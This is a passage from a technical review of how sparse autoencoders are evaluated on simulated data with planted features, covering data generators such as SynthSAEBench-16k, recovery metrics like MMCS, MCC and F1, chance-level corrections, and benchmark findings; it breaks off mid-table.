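Simpler methods of reading out the features can need far more dimensions. For 100 active features out of a million, Barin-Pacela and colleagues put the worst-case requirement for a linear readout at about 20,000 dimensions. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that a number of dimensions proportional to k log m is enough if a linear readout only has to succeed with high probability on a given input. A linear readout may therefore do well on typical inputs but fail on some combinations of features.

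An SAE's single encoder step is only slightly more powerful than a linear readout, and it uses the same weights for every activation. Researchers call this amortised inference, because the computation used to train the encoder is spread over all later inputs. The amortisation gap is the resulting loss of accuracy compared with solving for each activation separately. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that with at least two active features and fewer dimensions than features, such an encoder can't recover every sparse list correctly, even when compressed sensing can.

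The triangle shows why. With at most two features active and no negative strengths, every activation in the plane has exactly one correct list. Feature 2 is active between d₁ and d₂ and between d₂ and d₃, which together span 240 degrees. But a ReLU latent is positive only on one side of a straight line, and no half-plane contains a 240-degree wedge. So whatever weights training finds for the encoder, the latent for feature 2 will be zero on some activations where the feature is present.

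O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on planted data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time. They first supplied the true dictionary to test the encoder alone. Encoders with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE encoder at matching the true strengths. A solver that started from the SAE's output and improved it for each activation did best. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding, which solves for each activation separately, beat the SAE by more than 10% on strengths and about 10% on directions. The gap was larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. These tests used independent features and a basic SAE, so they don't show how large the gap is for newer designs.

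### Finding the cause of a failure

Compressed sensing assumes the dictionary is known, which Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, call unrealistic for neural networks. Learning the dictionary is a different problem, and it can be easier in one respect, because a method can combine evidence from many activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 equally common features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. Under the rule of thumb, this would require about 200 dimensions, but a TopK SAE still recovered 99.9% of the directions.

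The other three designs they tested found almost none of the features, although all had the right dictionary size and a target L0 of 20. A BatchTopK SAE, for instance, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE succeeded on the same data, so the data can't explain these failures. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that fixing the number of active latents per input leaves less room for alternative solutions, which would explain why BatchTopK did so much worse than TopK with the same average number of active latents.

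Swapping parts between methods can narrow down the cause further. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested SAEs on combinations of features that had not occurred together in training. An iterative solver recovered the active features almost perfectly when given the planted dictionary, but fell short with the SAE's learned dictionary because many of the learned directions were badly wrong. They conclude that dictionary learning limits SAEs more than the encoder does. This is compatible with the amortisation gap, since the encoder and dictionary train together, and in tests by O'Neill and colleagues better encoders also led to better directions.

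A further check can show whether an SAE finds the wrong directions because of its loss or its training. The experimenter fixes the decoder at the planted dictionary, trains only the encoder, and compares the final loss with that of an ordinary SAE with the same settings. If the planted dictionary gives the lower loss, ordinary training missed a better solution. If the ordinary SAE has the lower loss but the wrong directions, the problem is the loss, and longer training is unlikely to help. In the nested example, the L1 penalty on every input that contains both features would be 2 with the planted dictionary and 1.41 with the learned one.

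## Building simulated data with planted structure

Much of what statisticians have learned about generating artificial clusters applies to planting features. SAE researchers also have to plant features that overlap, fire together and form hierarchies.

### Choosing what to vary

Many properties of a dataset can change which clustering method does best. *Some Thoughts on Simulation Studies to Compare Clustering Methods* (Hennig, 2018) lists several, including the number of clusters, their sizes and shapes, the distances between them, the number of variables, and the presence of outliers. Designers often also add noise variables, which are measurements unrelated to the groups, such as the day of the week on which the botanist picked each flower.

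A factorial design combines every level of each factor with every level of the others. In *Generation of Random Clusters with Specified Degree of Separation*, Qiu and Joe (2006) use three numbers of clusters (3, 6 and 9), three degrees of separation, three numbers of informative variables (4, 8 and 20) and three numbers of noise variables. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, or cells. They generate three datasets for each cell, 243 in total, because a single dataset might be unusually easy or hard by chance.

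Crossing the factors can reveal effects that varying them one at a time would miss. Qiu and Joe used their 243 datasets to compare four ways of estimating the number of clusters. The true number of clusters explained less than 1% of the variation in how well the methods recovered the planted groups. Its interaction with the number of informative variables explained another 7%, so the effect of adding clusters depended on how many informative variables there were.

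No study can vary everything, so designers should choose factors that are likely to change the ranking of the methods. Hennig observes that almost all clustering studies vary the size of the dataset, which is very often the least interesting factor. Hennig also warns against assuming how a method will perform at settings between those tested. A method that does well with two clusters and with five will probably do well with three, but there are exceptions, partly because the relative positions of the clusters matter so much.

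### Controlling how much clusters overlap

Milligan's generator, published in 1985, places clusters one dimension at a time. It leaves a gap of random width between neighbouring clusters in the first dimension and lets them overlap in the others. It then draws points from a bell-shaped distribution around each centre and rejects those that fall outside the cluster's boundaries. Qiu and Joe point out that the user can't set the degree of separation, and that the number of clusters is easy to see in a plot of the first dimension against another. Their own generator lets the user set the separation and then rotates the data at random, so that plots of two dimensions generally don't reveal the number of clusters.

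OCLUS, which Steinley and Henson introduced in 2005, lets the user control how much clusters overlap but requires a lot of input. According to *MDCGen Multidimensional Dataset Generator for Clustering* (Iglesias, 2019), the user has to specify the overlap between each pair of adjacent clusters in every dimension. OCLUS can draw clusters from many kinds of distribution, but the variables are independent within each cluster. In the botanist's data, flowers with long petals would be no more likely than others of the same species to have long stems.

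MixSim, a package by Melnykov, Chen and Maitra (2012), reduces the user's choice to one or two numbers. It defines the overlap between two clusters as the sum of two error probabilities:

overlap = P(a point from cluster 1 looks more like cluster 2) + P(a point from cluster 2 looks more like cluster 1)

The comparison uses the true shapes, positions and sizes of the clusters. For example, suppose two round clouds of equal size each have a standard deviation of 1, and their centres are 4 units apart. A point is misclassified if it falls more than 2 units towards the other centre. This happens to 2.3% of the points in each cloud, so the overlap, which is the sum of the two rates, is 0.046. Qiu and Joe call clusters at this distance "close". At 8 units, their widest setting, the overlap is about 0.00006.

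MixSim draws the clusters' centres, shapes and relative sizes at random and calculates the overlap of every pair. It then expands or shrinks the clusters until the average or largest overlap reaches the value the user chose. The overlap also shows the best score that any method could achieve. With an overlap of 0.046 between two equal clusters, even someone who knew both distributions exactly would assign 2.3% of the points to the wrong cluster on average.

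Users of generators like these still have to translate a description such as "highly overlapping oblong clusters" into numerical settings. *Natural Language-Based Synthetic Data Generation for Cluster Analysis* (2023) proposes generating data directly from such descriptions.

### Settings from assumptions and settings from data

Van Mechelen and colleagues distinguish synthetic simulations from realistic ones. Synthetic simulations take their settings from technical assumptions, while realistic ones take structures, settings or distributions from an analysis of real data. A synthetic simulation of the botanist's flowers might use three round clusters of 100 points each. A realistic one might generate new flowers from estimates of each recorded species' average petal and stem lengths and of how the two lengths vary together.

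Simulated data makes it easier to find out why some datasets are difficult, because the designer can change one property and hold the others fixed. In collections of real datasets, the properties tend to be correlated. For instance, if the datasets with many clusters also have the most variables, it is hard to tell which property makes them difficult. Van Mechelen and colleagues recommend combining simulated and real data where possible.

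Realistic simulation is harder for SAEs because nobody can measure how often a true feature fires in a language model, whereas the botanist can measure the flowers of a known species. An experimenter can match properties of whole activations, such as their length, or copy the firing rates of an existing SAE's latents, but those rates may be wrong if the SAE has not found the true features. The three SAE generators described next are therefore mostly synthetic.

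### How SynthSAEBench-16k makes an activation

SynthSAEBench-16k is the standard dataset of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. Its generator first draws 16,384 random unit vectors in 768 dimensions, one for each feature, and adjusts them for 100 steps to reduce their overlaps. Every activation uses these same vectors. Some overlap is unavoidable, and the absolute cosine similarity between a feature's vector and its closest neighbour is about 0.15 on average.

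Each feature also has a target firing rate. The rates follow a power law, with the i-th feature's rate proportional to 1/√i before rescaling. They run from 0.4 for the most common feature to 0.0005 for the rarest.

To decide which features fire on an input, the generator draws a number for each feature from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A feature is a candidate to fire if its number exceeds a threshold. For a rate of 0.10 the threshold is 1.28, which 10% of draws exceed. The draws are correlated because, on average, a quarter of the variance in a draw comes from 25 random numbers that all features share. Each feature has its own weights for these numbers, and features with similar weights tend to pass their thresholds together. This method lets the designer change the correlations without changing the rates. The correlations in SynthSAEBench-16k are weak, typically around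 0.05, positive or negative, for a pair of draws.

Hierarchy creates much stronger dependence. The generator arranges some of the features in 128 trees. Each tree has three levels below its root, and every feature above the bottom level has four children. The trees contain 128 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64) = 10,880 features, and the other 5,504 stand alone. A child can fire only if its parent does, and at most one child of a parent can fire at a time. If several siblings pass their thresholds, the generator picks one at random.

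These rules would make children rarer than intended, so the generator lowers their thresholds to compensate. Suppose "dog" has a target rate of 0.10 and four breeds have target rates of 0.01 each. Each breed must then fire on one in ten dog inputs. The generator multiplies this probability by 1.3 to make up for inputs where a sibling wins, which gives 0.13 and a threshold of 1.13. If the draws were independent, the final rate would be about 0.0107, close to the target. The correction can't always succeed, because four exclusive children can't together fire more often than their parent.

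The generator draws the strength of each candidate from a bell curve and sets negative values to zero. The mean strength falls from 5.0 for the most common feature to 4.0 for the rarest. The generator then multiplies a child's strength by its parent's strength divided by the parent's mean strength, so a strong "dog" signal comes with a strong "golden retriever" signal.

Here is how this might work for six features on one input. The names and draws are made up, since the real features have only numbers.

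| Feature | Threshold | Draw | Strength drawn | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.28 | 1.60 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Golden retriever (child of dog) | 1.13 | 1.40 | 4.8 | 4.8 × 5.5/5.0 = 5.28 |
| Poodle (child of dog) | 1.13 | 1.20 | 5.1 | 0, because golden retriever won the random choice |
| Bird | 1.28 | 0.20 | none | 0 |
| Sparrow (child of bird) | 1.13 | 1.50 | 4.7 | 0, because bird did not fire |
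| French | 1.64 | 1.90 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Finally, the generator adds up the active directions, weighted by their strengths:

a = 5.5 d(dog) + 5.28 d(golden retriever) + 4.6 d(French) + b

Here b is a fixed offset of length 0.5. If the three directions were exactly perpendicular, their sum would have a length of √(5.5² + 5.28² + 4.6²) ≈ 8.9. A full activation has 34 active features on average, so its length should be roughly √34 × 4.9 ≈ 29. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report an average length of 28, which matches activations from layer 10 of Pythia-160M.

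The SAE receives only the 768 numbers in a. Although "poodle" is inactive, its direction overlaps slightly with the directions of the active features. If its cosine similarity with "dog" is 0.15, "dog" alone adds 0.15 × 5.5 ≈ 0.8 to its reading. The contributions from all 34 active features partly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 28/√768 ≈ 1 in each reading, compared with a strength of nearly 5 for an active feature.

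The documentation by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gives the full settings and the random seed, so anyone can generate more of the same data. They recommend training on 200 million activations, enough for a feature with a rate of 0.0005 to appear about 100,000 times. They also recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably have fewer latents than the model has features. An SAE of this size can't give every planted feature its own latent, so the benchmark tests which features the SAE finds and how cleanly it separates them from the rest.

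### Two simpler generators

Korznikov and colleagues plant 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions, or 32 per dimension. They chose this ratio because earlier tests typically planted about two features per dimension, while SAEs for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension. The features fire independently, with an average of 20 active at a time.

The data comes in two versions. In one, every feature has a firing rate of 20/3,200 = 0.00625. In the other, rates range from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale to imitate the long tail of rare features seen in practice. About 19% of the features in this second version have rates above 0.01, and these account for about 84% of all firings. The directions, strengths and average number of active features are set the same way in both versions, so comparing the two shows how unequal rates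 affect recovery.

Plascencia uses a smaller dataset to study absorption, with 256 features in 64 dimensions. Without nesting, each feature fires independently on one input in 32, so an input has 8 active features on average. The generator groups the features into 128 pairs and nests a chosen share of them. In a nested pair, the child fires only when its own random draw and its parent's both succeed. The strength of each active feature is uniform between 1 and 2.

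Nesting therefore changes two things at once, as Plascencia points out. A nested child depends on its parent, but it is also 32 times rarer than its parent, firing on one input in 1,024, or about 256 times in a training set of 262,144 activations. If nested children are harder to recover, rarity could be the reason. One control would be to add features that fire independently on one input in 1,024. Raising the child's rate to 1/32 instead would not help, because the child would then fire every time its parent did, and the two might be indistinguishable in the data.

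| | SynthSAEBench-16k | Korznikov and colleagues | Plascencia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features and dimensions | 16,384 in 768 | 3,200 in 100 | 256 in 64 |
| Average number active | 34 | 20 | 8, or about 4 if all pairs are nested |
| Firing rates | Power law | Equal or long-tailed | Equal, except for nested children |
| Correlated firing | Yes | No | Only within nested pairs |
| Hierarchy | Trees with four levels | No | Parent–child pairs |
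| Exclusive siblings | Yes | No | No |
| Strengths | Bell-shaped, means of 4 to 5 | Log-normal, around 1 | Uniform, 1 to 2 |
| Strength depends on parent | Yes, within trees | No | No |
| Fixed offset | Yes | No | No |
| Random noise in the activation | No | No | No |
| Features that are not single directions | No | No | No |

### How hard the data are

The next table applies a rule of thumb from compressed sensing to each dataset. Under this rule, recovering k active features out of m takes about 2k ln(m/k) dimensions. The last column gives √(k/D), where D is the number of dimensions. This is the typical error that other features cause in the reading of one feature, as a share of a typical feature strength. The error matters more for an SAE with a one-step encoder than for a solver that works on each activation separately.

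| Data | Dimensions needed by the rule | Dimensions available | Interference in one reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthSAEBench-16k | 420 | 768 | 21% |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 203 | 100 | 45% |
| Plascencia, no nesting | 55 | 64 | 35% |
| Plascencia, all pairs nested | 34 | 64 | 25% |

SynthSAEBench-16k has by far the most features but the least interference. Under the rule, it needs about 55% of its 768 dimensions, roughly the same share as Plascencia's data with all pairs nested. The rule would allow about 70 features to be active at once, twice the average number in this dataset. Korznikov and colleagues' data are well over the limit, since their 100 dimensions would allow only about 8 active features.

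Plascencia's data without nesting are close to the limit. They satisfy the rule on average, but the number of active features varies between inputs. With 10 active features, the rule requires 65 dimensions, and about 28% of inputs have at least 10. *Simple Bounds for Recovering Low-complexity Models* (2011) gives a more careful bound for finite problems, 2k ln(m/k) + 5k/4, which requires slightly more than 64 dimensions even for 8 active features.

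The rule comes from a fairly sharp transition that Tropp (2014) describes for random Gaussian directions in *Convex recovery of a structured signal from independent random linear measurements*. Minimising the L1 norm very probably recovers the right strengths somewhat above a critical number of dimensions, and very probably fails somewhat below it. According to *Nonuniform Sparse Recovery with Subgaussian Matrices* (2010), the factor of 2 is the best possible when only a tiny share of the features is active. We should therefore expect L1 minimisation to often get the strengths wrong on the data of Korznikov and colleagues, even when it is given the planted directions. Forbidding negative strengths, which the standard rule allows, would help somewhat.

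The directions may still be learnable, since a TopK SAE found nearly all of them in the version with equal rates. The rule also treats all features as equally likely, so it overstates the difficulty of the long-tailed version for a solver with information about which features are common.

A dataset that satisfies the rule can still be hard for an SAE. The rule doesn't account for the SAE having to learn the directions, for rare features appearing too seldom in training, or for hierarchies that can give the wrong dictionary a lower loss. For example, nesting all of Plascencia's pairs reduces the requirement from 55 dimensions to 34 but also creates the conditions for absorption.

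### Matching the data to the method

A generator can favour a method by producing data that match the method's assumptions. Van Mechelen and colleagues say that a fair comparison should not rely only on such data. For example, MixSim's standard data consist of bell-shaped clouds, which suits methods that fit clouds of that shape. Hennig warns that, given enough points, such a method will split a cluster that is only approximately bell-shaped into several. A comparison that used only standard MixSim data would not reveal this weakness. The designer can check for it by using MixSim's option to transform the variables so that the clusters are no longer bell-shaped.

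The assumptions of SAEs are less obvious. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives them from the region of activation space in which each latent can fire. A latent can fire on one concept and nothing else only if this region fits the way the network arranges its concepts.

A latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE fires on one side of a flat boundary, so these designs assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the others. Suppose three concepts lie along the same direction at strengths of 1, 2 and 3. No flat boundary can isolate the middle one, so any latent that fires on it also fires on at least one of its neighbours.

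In a TopK SAE, a latent is active only if it is among the k largest, which gives the regions where latents are active more flexible shapes. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that TopK can handle some concepts that a flat boundary can't separate, provided the concepts point in different enough directions. However, TopK uses the same number of latents on every input, which builds in the assumption that every concept occupies the same number of dimensions. There is evidence that language models represent some concepts, such as truth, along one dimension and others, such as the days of the week, in a two-dimensional plane. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can adapt by using more latents for some concepts than for others.

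Hindupur and colleagues found that existing SAEs missed concepts that didn't fit the SAEs' assumptions, both in simulated data and in real activations. They also designed a new SAE, SpaDE, to handle curved boundaries and concepts of different dimensions. Their data are reasonable for showing what SpaDE adds, but a general ranking of SAEs would also require data without the properties SpaDE was built for.

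The same reasoning applies to the three SAE generators. A dataset with exactly 20 active features on every input would suit a TopK SAE with k set to 20. Korznikov and colleagues avoid this by letting features fire independently, so the number active usually falls between about 11 and 29. In SynthSAEBench-16k, strengths are rarely close to zero, which makes it easier for a JumpReLU latent's threshold to separate real firing from interference. The trees may favour Matryoshka SAEs, because parents have higher target rates than their children and Matryoshka training tends to put common, general features in the early latents. Rerunning the benchmark without trees would show how much of any advantage depends on them.

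All three generators assume that every feature is a single direction, whatever their settings. This assumption favours SAEs over methods designed to find other kinds of structure, though it needn't favour one SAE design over another. A designer could instead plant the days of the week as points around a circle, but it would then be less clear what counts as recovery. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two ways of capturing such a shape, either with a group of directions that span the space containing it or with a set of landmark points along it. Either could describe the circle well, but both would count as failures under a score that requires one latent per planted feature.

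## Scoring how much was recovered

After running a method on planted data, the experimenter has to compare its output with the planted structure and summarise the match in a few numbers. The same output can look much better or worse depending on which scores are used.

### Counting pairs of objects

A clustering algorithm numbers its groups arbitrarily, so its group 1 may correspond to the third species in a botanist's classification. Pair counting avoids this problem by checking, for every pair of objects, whether each grouping puts the two together or apart. The Rand index is the share of pairs on which the two groupings agree.

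Suppose six flowers belong to two species, {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, and an algorithm returns {A, B} and {C, D, E, F}. Of the 15 pairs, 4 are together in both groupings and 6 are apart in both, so the Rand index is 10/15 = 0.67. But random groupings would also agree on many pairs. The adjusted Rand index, which Hubert and Arabie proposed in 1985, corrects for this. *Adjusted Concordance Index* (2015) gives its general form:

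adjusted index = (index − expected index) / (maximum index − expected index)

Let N be the number of pairs, P the number together in the planted grouping, Q the number together in the algorithm's grouping, and T the number together in both. If we shuffle the objects at random but keep the group sizes, T is PQ/N on average. The adjusted Rand index is then

(T − PQ/N) / ((P + Q)/2 − PQ/N)

For the flowers, this is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32. A score of 1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 is the average score expected by chance.

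The correction doesn't stop large clusters from dominating the score. A cluster of 20 objects contains 190 pairs, while a cluster of 8 contains 28. Warrens and van der Hoef (2019), in *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs*, give an example with two clusters of each size. The adjusted Rand index is 0.90 if a method finds the large clusters perfectly but mixes up the small ones, and 0.36 in the reverse case. They also ran k-means on 336 bacterial proteins from eight classes. The index was 0.73, even though the two smallest classes had two proteins each and the algorithm put the members of each pair in different clusters.

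Rare features raise the same problem for SAEs, but SAEs can't be scored with the adjusted Rand index. Van Mechelen and colleagues point out that the index only makes sense when each object belongs to exactly one group, whereas a simulated activation may contain dozens of planted features. Scoring an SAE therefore requires pairing its latents with the planted features before comparing them.

### Scores for directions

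Let d₁ to d_N be the planted directions and w₁ to w_L the latents' decoder directions, all of length 1. The inner product of two directions is then their cosine similarity. There are four common scores:

MMCS = (1/N) × the sum, over all features i, of the largest dᵢ·wⱼ

MCC = (1/min(L, N)) × the sum of |dᵢ·wⱼ| over matched pairs

uniqueness = (number of different features that are closest to at least one latent) / L

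recovered share = (number of features with a latent above a chosen similarity) / N

Under MMCS, several features can share one latent. MCC pairs latents and features one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total. It ignores signs, so a latent that points exactly opposite to its feature gets the maximum score. Ignoring signs is reasonable for data like Song and colleagues', where strengths can be negative. When planted strengths and latent values are never negative, a reversed latent is wrong, and keeping the sign is safer.

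As an example, take three perpendicular features. Latents 1 and 2 both equal feature 1, and latent 3 lies halfway between features 2 and 3. The similarities are:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Feature 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

- **MMCS** is (1 + 0.71 + 0.71)/3 = 0.80, because features 2 and 3 can both use latent 3.
- **MCC** is (1 + 0.71 + 0)/3 = 0.57, because one of those two features has to take the spare copy of feature 1.
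- **Uniqueness** is 2/3, because latents 1 and 2 have the same closest feature.
- **The recovered share** at a threshold of 0.8 is 1/3, because only feature 1 passes.

An SAE can have an MMCS as high as 0.80 when it has isolated only one feature out of three. If there are at least as many latents as features and both metrics ignore signs, MCC can't exceed MMCS. A large gap suggests that several features share a latent. The gap can be small in practice. When Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs from different training runs, allowing latents to be matched more than once raised the average similarity only slightly.

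The abbreviation MCC is ambiguous. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the correlation between latent values and planted strengths, and calls the matched direction score DCS.

### Scores for firing

Firing scores treat each latent as a detector for one planted feature:

precision = share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present

recall = share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires

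F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average each of these over all latents. Plain accuracy would be a poor substitute because, if a feature fires on 0.05% of inputs, a latent that never fires is right 99.95% of the time. The unadjusted Rand index has a similar weakness, since both groupings usually put most pairs of objects in different groups.

Firing scores detect absorption that direction scores can miss. Suppose "dog" fires on 10% of inputs and each of four breeds fires on 1%, with no two breeds on the same input. If the breed latents have all absorbed the "dog" direction, the "dog" latent may have exactly the right direction but fail to fire on the 40% of dog inputs that contain one of these breeds. Its cosine similarity and precision are then both 1, but its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.75.

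The score for the golden retriever latent depends on how we match it to a feature. If "dog" has strength 5 and "golden retriever" 4.5, the latent's direction has a similarity of 0.74 with "dog" and 0.67 with "golden retriever". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match by direction, so they would score it as a "dog" detector with a recall of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) instead matches each latent to the feature whose firing it tracks best. Under that rule, the latent is a perfect detector of golden retrievers, with an F1 of 1. Benchmark designers should state which rule they use, because matching by direction penalises the absorbed direction, while matching by firing tests whether the latent is useful as a detector.

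None of these scores measures how closely the latent values match the planted strengths. An experimenter can measure this with the correlation that Choi and colleagues report. One of their TopK SAEs scored 0.98 on directions but only 0.86 on this correlation.

### How the choices change the verdict

A latent with a similarity of 0.8 to a feature can be 0.8 parts that feature and 0.6 parts something perpendicular to it. At a similarity of 0.95, the perpendicular part can be at most 0.31. In the best setting Plascencia tested, an average of 23 of the 256 planted features had a latent with a similarity above 0.90. At Plascencia's official threshold of 0.95, no setting averaged more than about 9.

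A low threshold can also let one latent count for two features. At a threshold of 0.8, this is possible if the two features have a similarity of at least 0.28, because a latent halfway between them has a similarity of at least 0.8 with both. Such pairs are common in the data of Korznikov and colleagues, who plant 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that their count doesn't require one-to-one matching.

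The score also depends on whether we average over features or latents. MMCS averages each feature's similarity to its closest latent. If we instead average each latent's similarity to its closest feature, the three-feature example scores (1 + 1 + 0.71)/3 = 0.90 rather than 0.80. If all three latents were copies of feature 1, the average over latents would be 1 and the average over features would be 0.33. For this reason, *Group-SAE* (2024), which uses MMCS to compare two sets of SAEs, states which set it averages over.

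The scores diverge further when the dictionary is smaller than the planted one. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, as in SynthSAEBench-16k, compare an SAE whose latents each equal a different feature with one whose latents each lie midway between four features, so that together they cover them all:

| Score | One feature per latent | Four features per latent |
|---|---|---|
| MMCS | 0.35 | 0.50 |
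| MCC | 1 | 0.50 |
| Recovered share at 0.8 | 25% | 0% |

MMCS gives the higher score to the SAE that has isolated no features, so it is a poor choice for narrow dictionaries. MCC ranks the two SAEs correctly, but it divides by the number of latents, so the first SAE gets a perfect score despite lacking 12,288 features. When there are more latents than features, MCC leaves the surplus latents out of the score.

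MMCS and the recovered share give rare and common features equal weight. We could instead weight each feature by how often it fires. In the long-tailed data of Korznikov and colleagues, an SAE that recovered only the features with firing rates above 0.01 would score about 19% unweighted and 84% weighted. The weighted score measures how much of a typical input the SAE accounts for. Someone looking for rare features needs the unweighted score, which measures how complete the SAE's list of features is.

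### Chance levels

Even a random dictionary has some latents that lie fairly close to planted features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the exact distribution for random directions. If there are L random latents in D dimensions, the probability that none has an absolute similarity above x with a given feature is

F(x²)^L

where F is the cumulative distribution function of a Beta(1/2, (D − 1)/2) distribution. The formula gives these averages for the closest latent:

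| Random latents | Dimensions | Average similarity of the closest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 3,200 | 100 | 0.36 |
| 4,096 | 768 | 0.14 |
| 16,384 | 768 | 0.15 |

The number of dimensions matters much more than the number of latents. (The paper's shorthand, √(ln L / D), gives only 0.11 for the last row.) Keeping the sign, as Korznikov and colleagues do, lowers the average only slightly for their data, to 0.35, but more in three dimensions, to 0.50. The MMCS of 0.80 in the three-feature example is therefore less impressive than it looks, particularly if the score ignores signs.

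We can correct for chance as the adjusted Rand index does, by computing (score − chance)/(1 − chance). An MMCS of 0.50 becomes 0.23 if chance is 0.35, but 0.41 if chance is 0.15. For MCC, the simplest way to find the chance level is to score a random dictionary of the same size with the same code. The share of features recovered at a threshold of 0.8 needs no correction in 100 or more dimensions, because random latents almost never come that close to a true feature.

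Chance also raises firing scores, and more for common features. A latent that fires on every input has an F1 of 0.57 for a feature present in 40% of inputs, but only 0.001 for a feature present in 0.05% of them.

### Why explained variance is not a recovery score

Explained variance is calculated without using the planted directions, so a wrong dictionary can get a perfect score. In the example of three colours and three shapes, suppose every input has one of each, both with strength 1, and the six planted directions are perpendicular. The SAE with nine latents, one for each combination, can then reach an explained variance of 1 with a lower L0 than the planted dictionary. But each latent has a similarity of only 0.71 with its colour and its shape, so none of the six features counts as recovered at a threshold of 0.8.

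Suppose another SAE has the six planted directions and fires on exactly the right inputs, but its latent values are half the planted strengths. An L1 penalty shrinks values in this way, though usually by less. Even with the best possible offset, the reconstruction misses half of each activation's deviation from the average. The error is squared, so explained variance is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which is lower than the score of the SAE with the wrong dictionary.

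Explained variance also gives more weight to common features, much as pair counting gives more weight to large clusters. A feature that fires independently with probability p and fixed strength s contributes p(1 − p)s² to the total variance. At equal strength, a feature that fires with probability 0.4 contributes about 480 times as much as one that fires with probability 0.0005. An SAE can therefore miss most of the rare features and still explain nearly as much variance.

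Trained SAEs can also reconstruct activations without finding the planted directions. When Choi and colleagues planted 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, a TopK SAE explained 40% of the variance, but its average matched similarity was 0.18, barely above chance.

### Which scores to report together

Van Mechelen and colleagues advise choosing criteria before comparing methods, and using several where appropriate. For planted features, a sensible minimum is MCC, the share of features recovered at two thresholds (such as 0.8 and 0.95), uniqueness, and the precision and recall of firing. MCC penalises duplicated and mixed latents, while the recovered share reveals features that a small dictionary leaves out. Uniqueness is needed alongside F1, which combines precision and recall, because a thousand copies of one perfect detector would have a perfect average F1.

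Results should include precision and recall as well as F1, because a latent that fires too often needs a different fix from one that misses cases. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that direction scores and firing scores peak at different values of L0, so tuning L0 on one may make the other worse.

Each score should come with its chance level and a breakdown by how often the features fire. If the data contain hierarchies, a breakdown by hierarchy level is just as important. Explained variance and L0 are still worth reporting to describe the SAE, and a high explained variance with a low MCC is a sign that the SAE reconstructs the data using features other than the true ones.

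## What simulated tests have found about sparse autoencoders

Four studies from 2026 provide most of the large-scale evidence on how well SAEs recover planted features. All four found that an SAE can reconstruct activations well with the wrong features, but their results differ on which SAE design is best.

### Which designs did best on SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE on SynthSAEBench-16k: L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit. Each SAE had 4,096 latents and trained on 200 million activations. They tested L0 values from 15 to 45, a range that includes the planted average of 34, and used five random seeds at each value. L1 and JumpReLU SAEs have no direct setting for L0, so a controller adjusted their sparsity penalty during training until they reached the target L0.

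Matryoshka SAEs recovered the planted features best, with the highest MCC and the highest F1, which peaked at about 0.88, but their explained variance was poor. Matching pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance but scored poorly on recovery. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs performed about equally well. Results for most designs barely varied between seeds, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the ranking, although every seed used the same planted dictionary.

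For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained logistic regression probes, simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples. The probes averaged an F1 of 0.974, so a linear detector can identify features very well from the activations. But the gap between 0.88 and 0.974 overstates the SAEs' disadvantage, because the probes covered only the 4,096 most common features and each had a firing threshold tuned to maximise its F1. An SAE latent counted as firing whenever its value was above zero, and its closest feature could be rare. Tuning a threshold for each latent would show how much of the gap remains.

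The width of the SAEs also limits what we can conclude, because having too few latents encourages mixing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this as part of the problem to solve. They conclude that SAE designs and training are the bottleneck, because the data satisfy the linear representation hypothesis. Results from SAEs with 16,384 latents would make that conclusion more convincing.

The overall pattern held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the strength of the correlations, the firing rates and the depth of the hierarchies. The main exception was that L1 SAEs had the highest MCC when feature strengths varied widely. The reason remains unclear. More variable strengths generally raised MCC but lowered F1. They suggest that strong firings make a feature's direction easier to learn, while weak ones are hard to tell from interference.

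### Precision and recall as L0 changes

As L0 increased, the SAEs detected more of the occurrences of each feature but also produced more false alarms. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a latent points exactly along the rarest feature in SynthSAEBench-16k, which has an average strength of 4 and fires on 0.05% of inputs. Overlaps with other active features add a typical error of about 1 to the latent's reading. If these errors follow a bell curve and the strength is always 4, the latent's firing threshold has this effect:

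| Latent fires when its reading exceeds | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84% | 24% |
| 4 | 50% | 89% |

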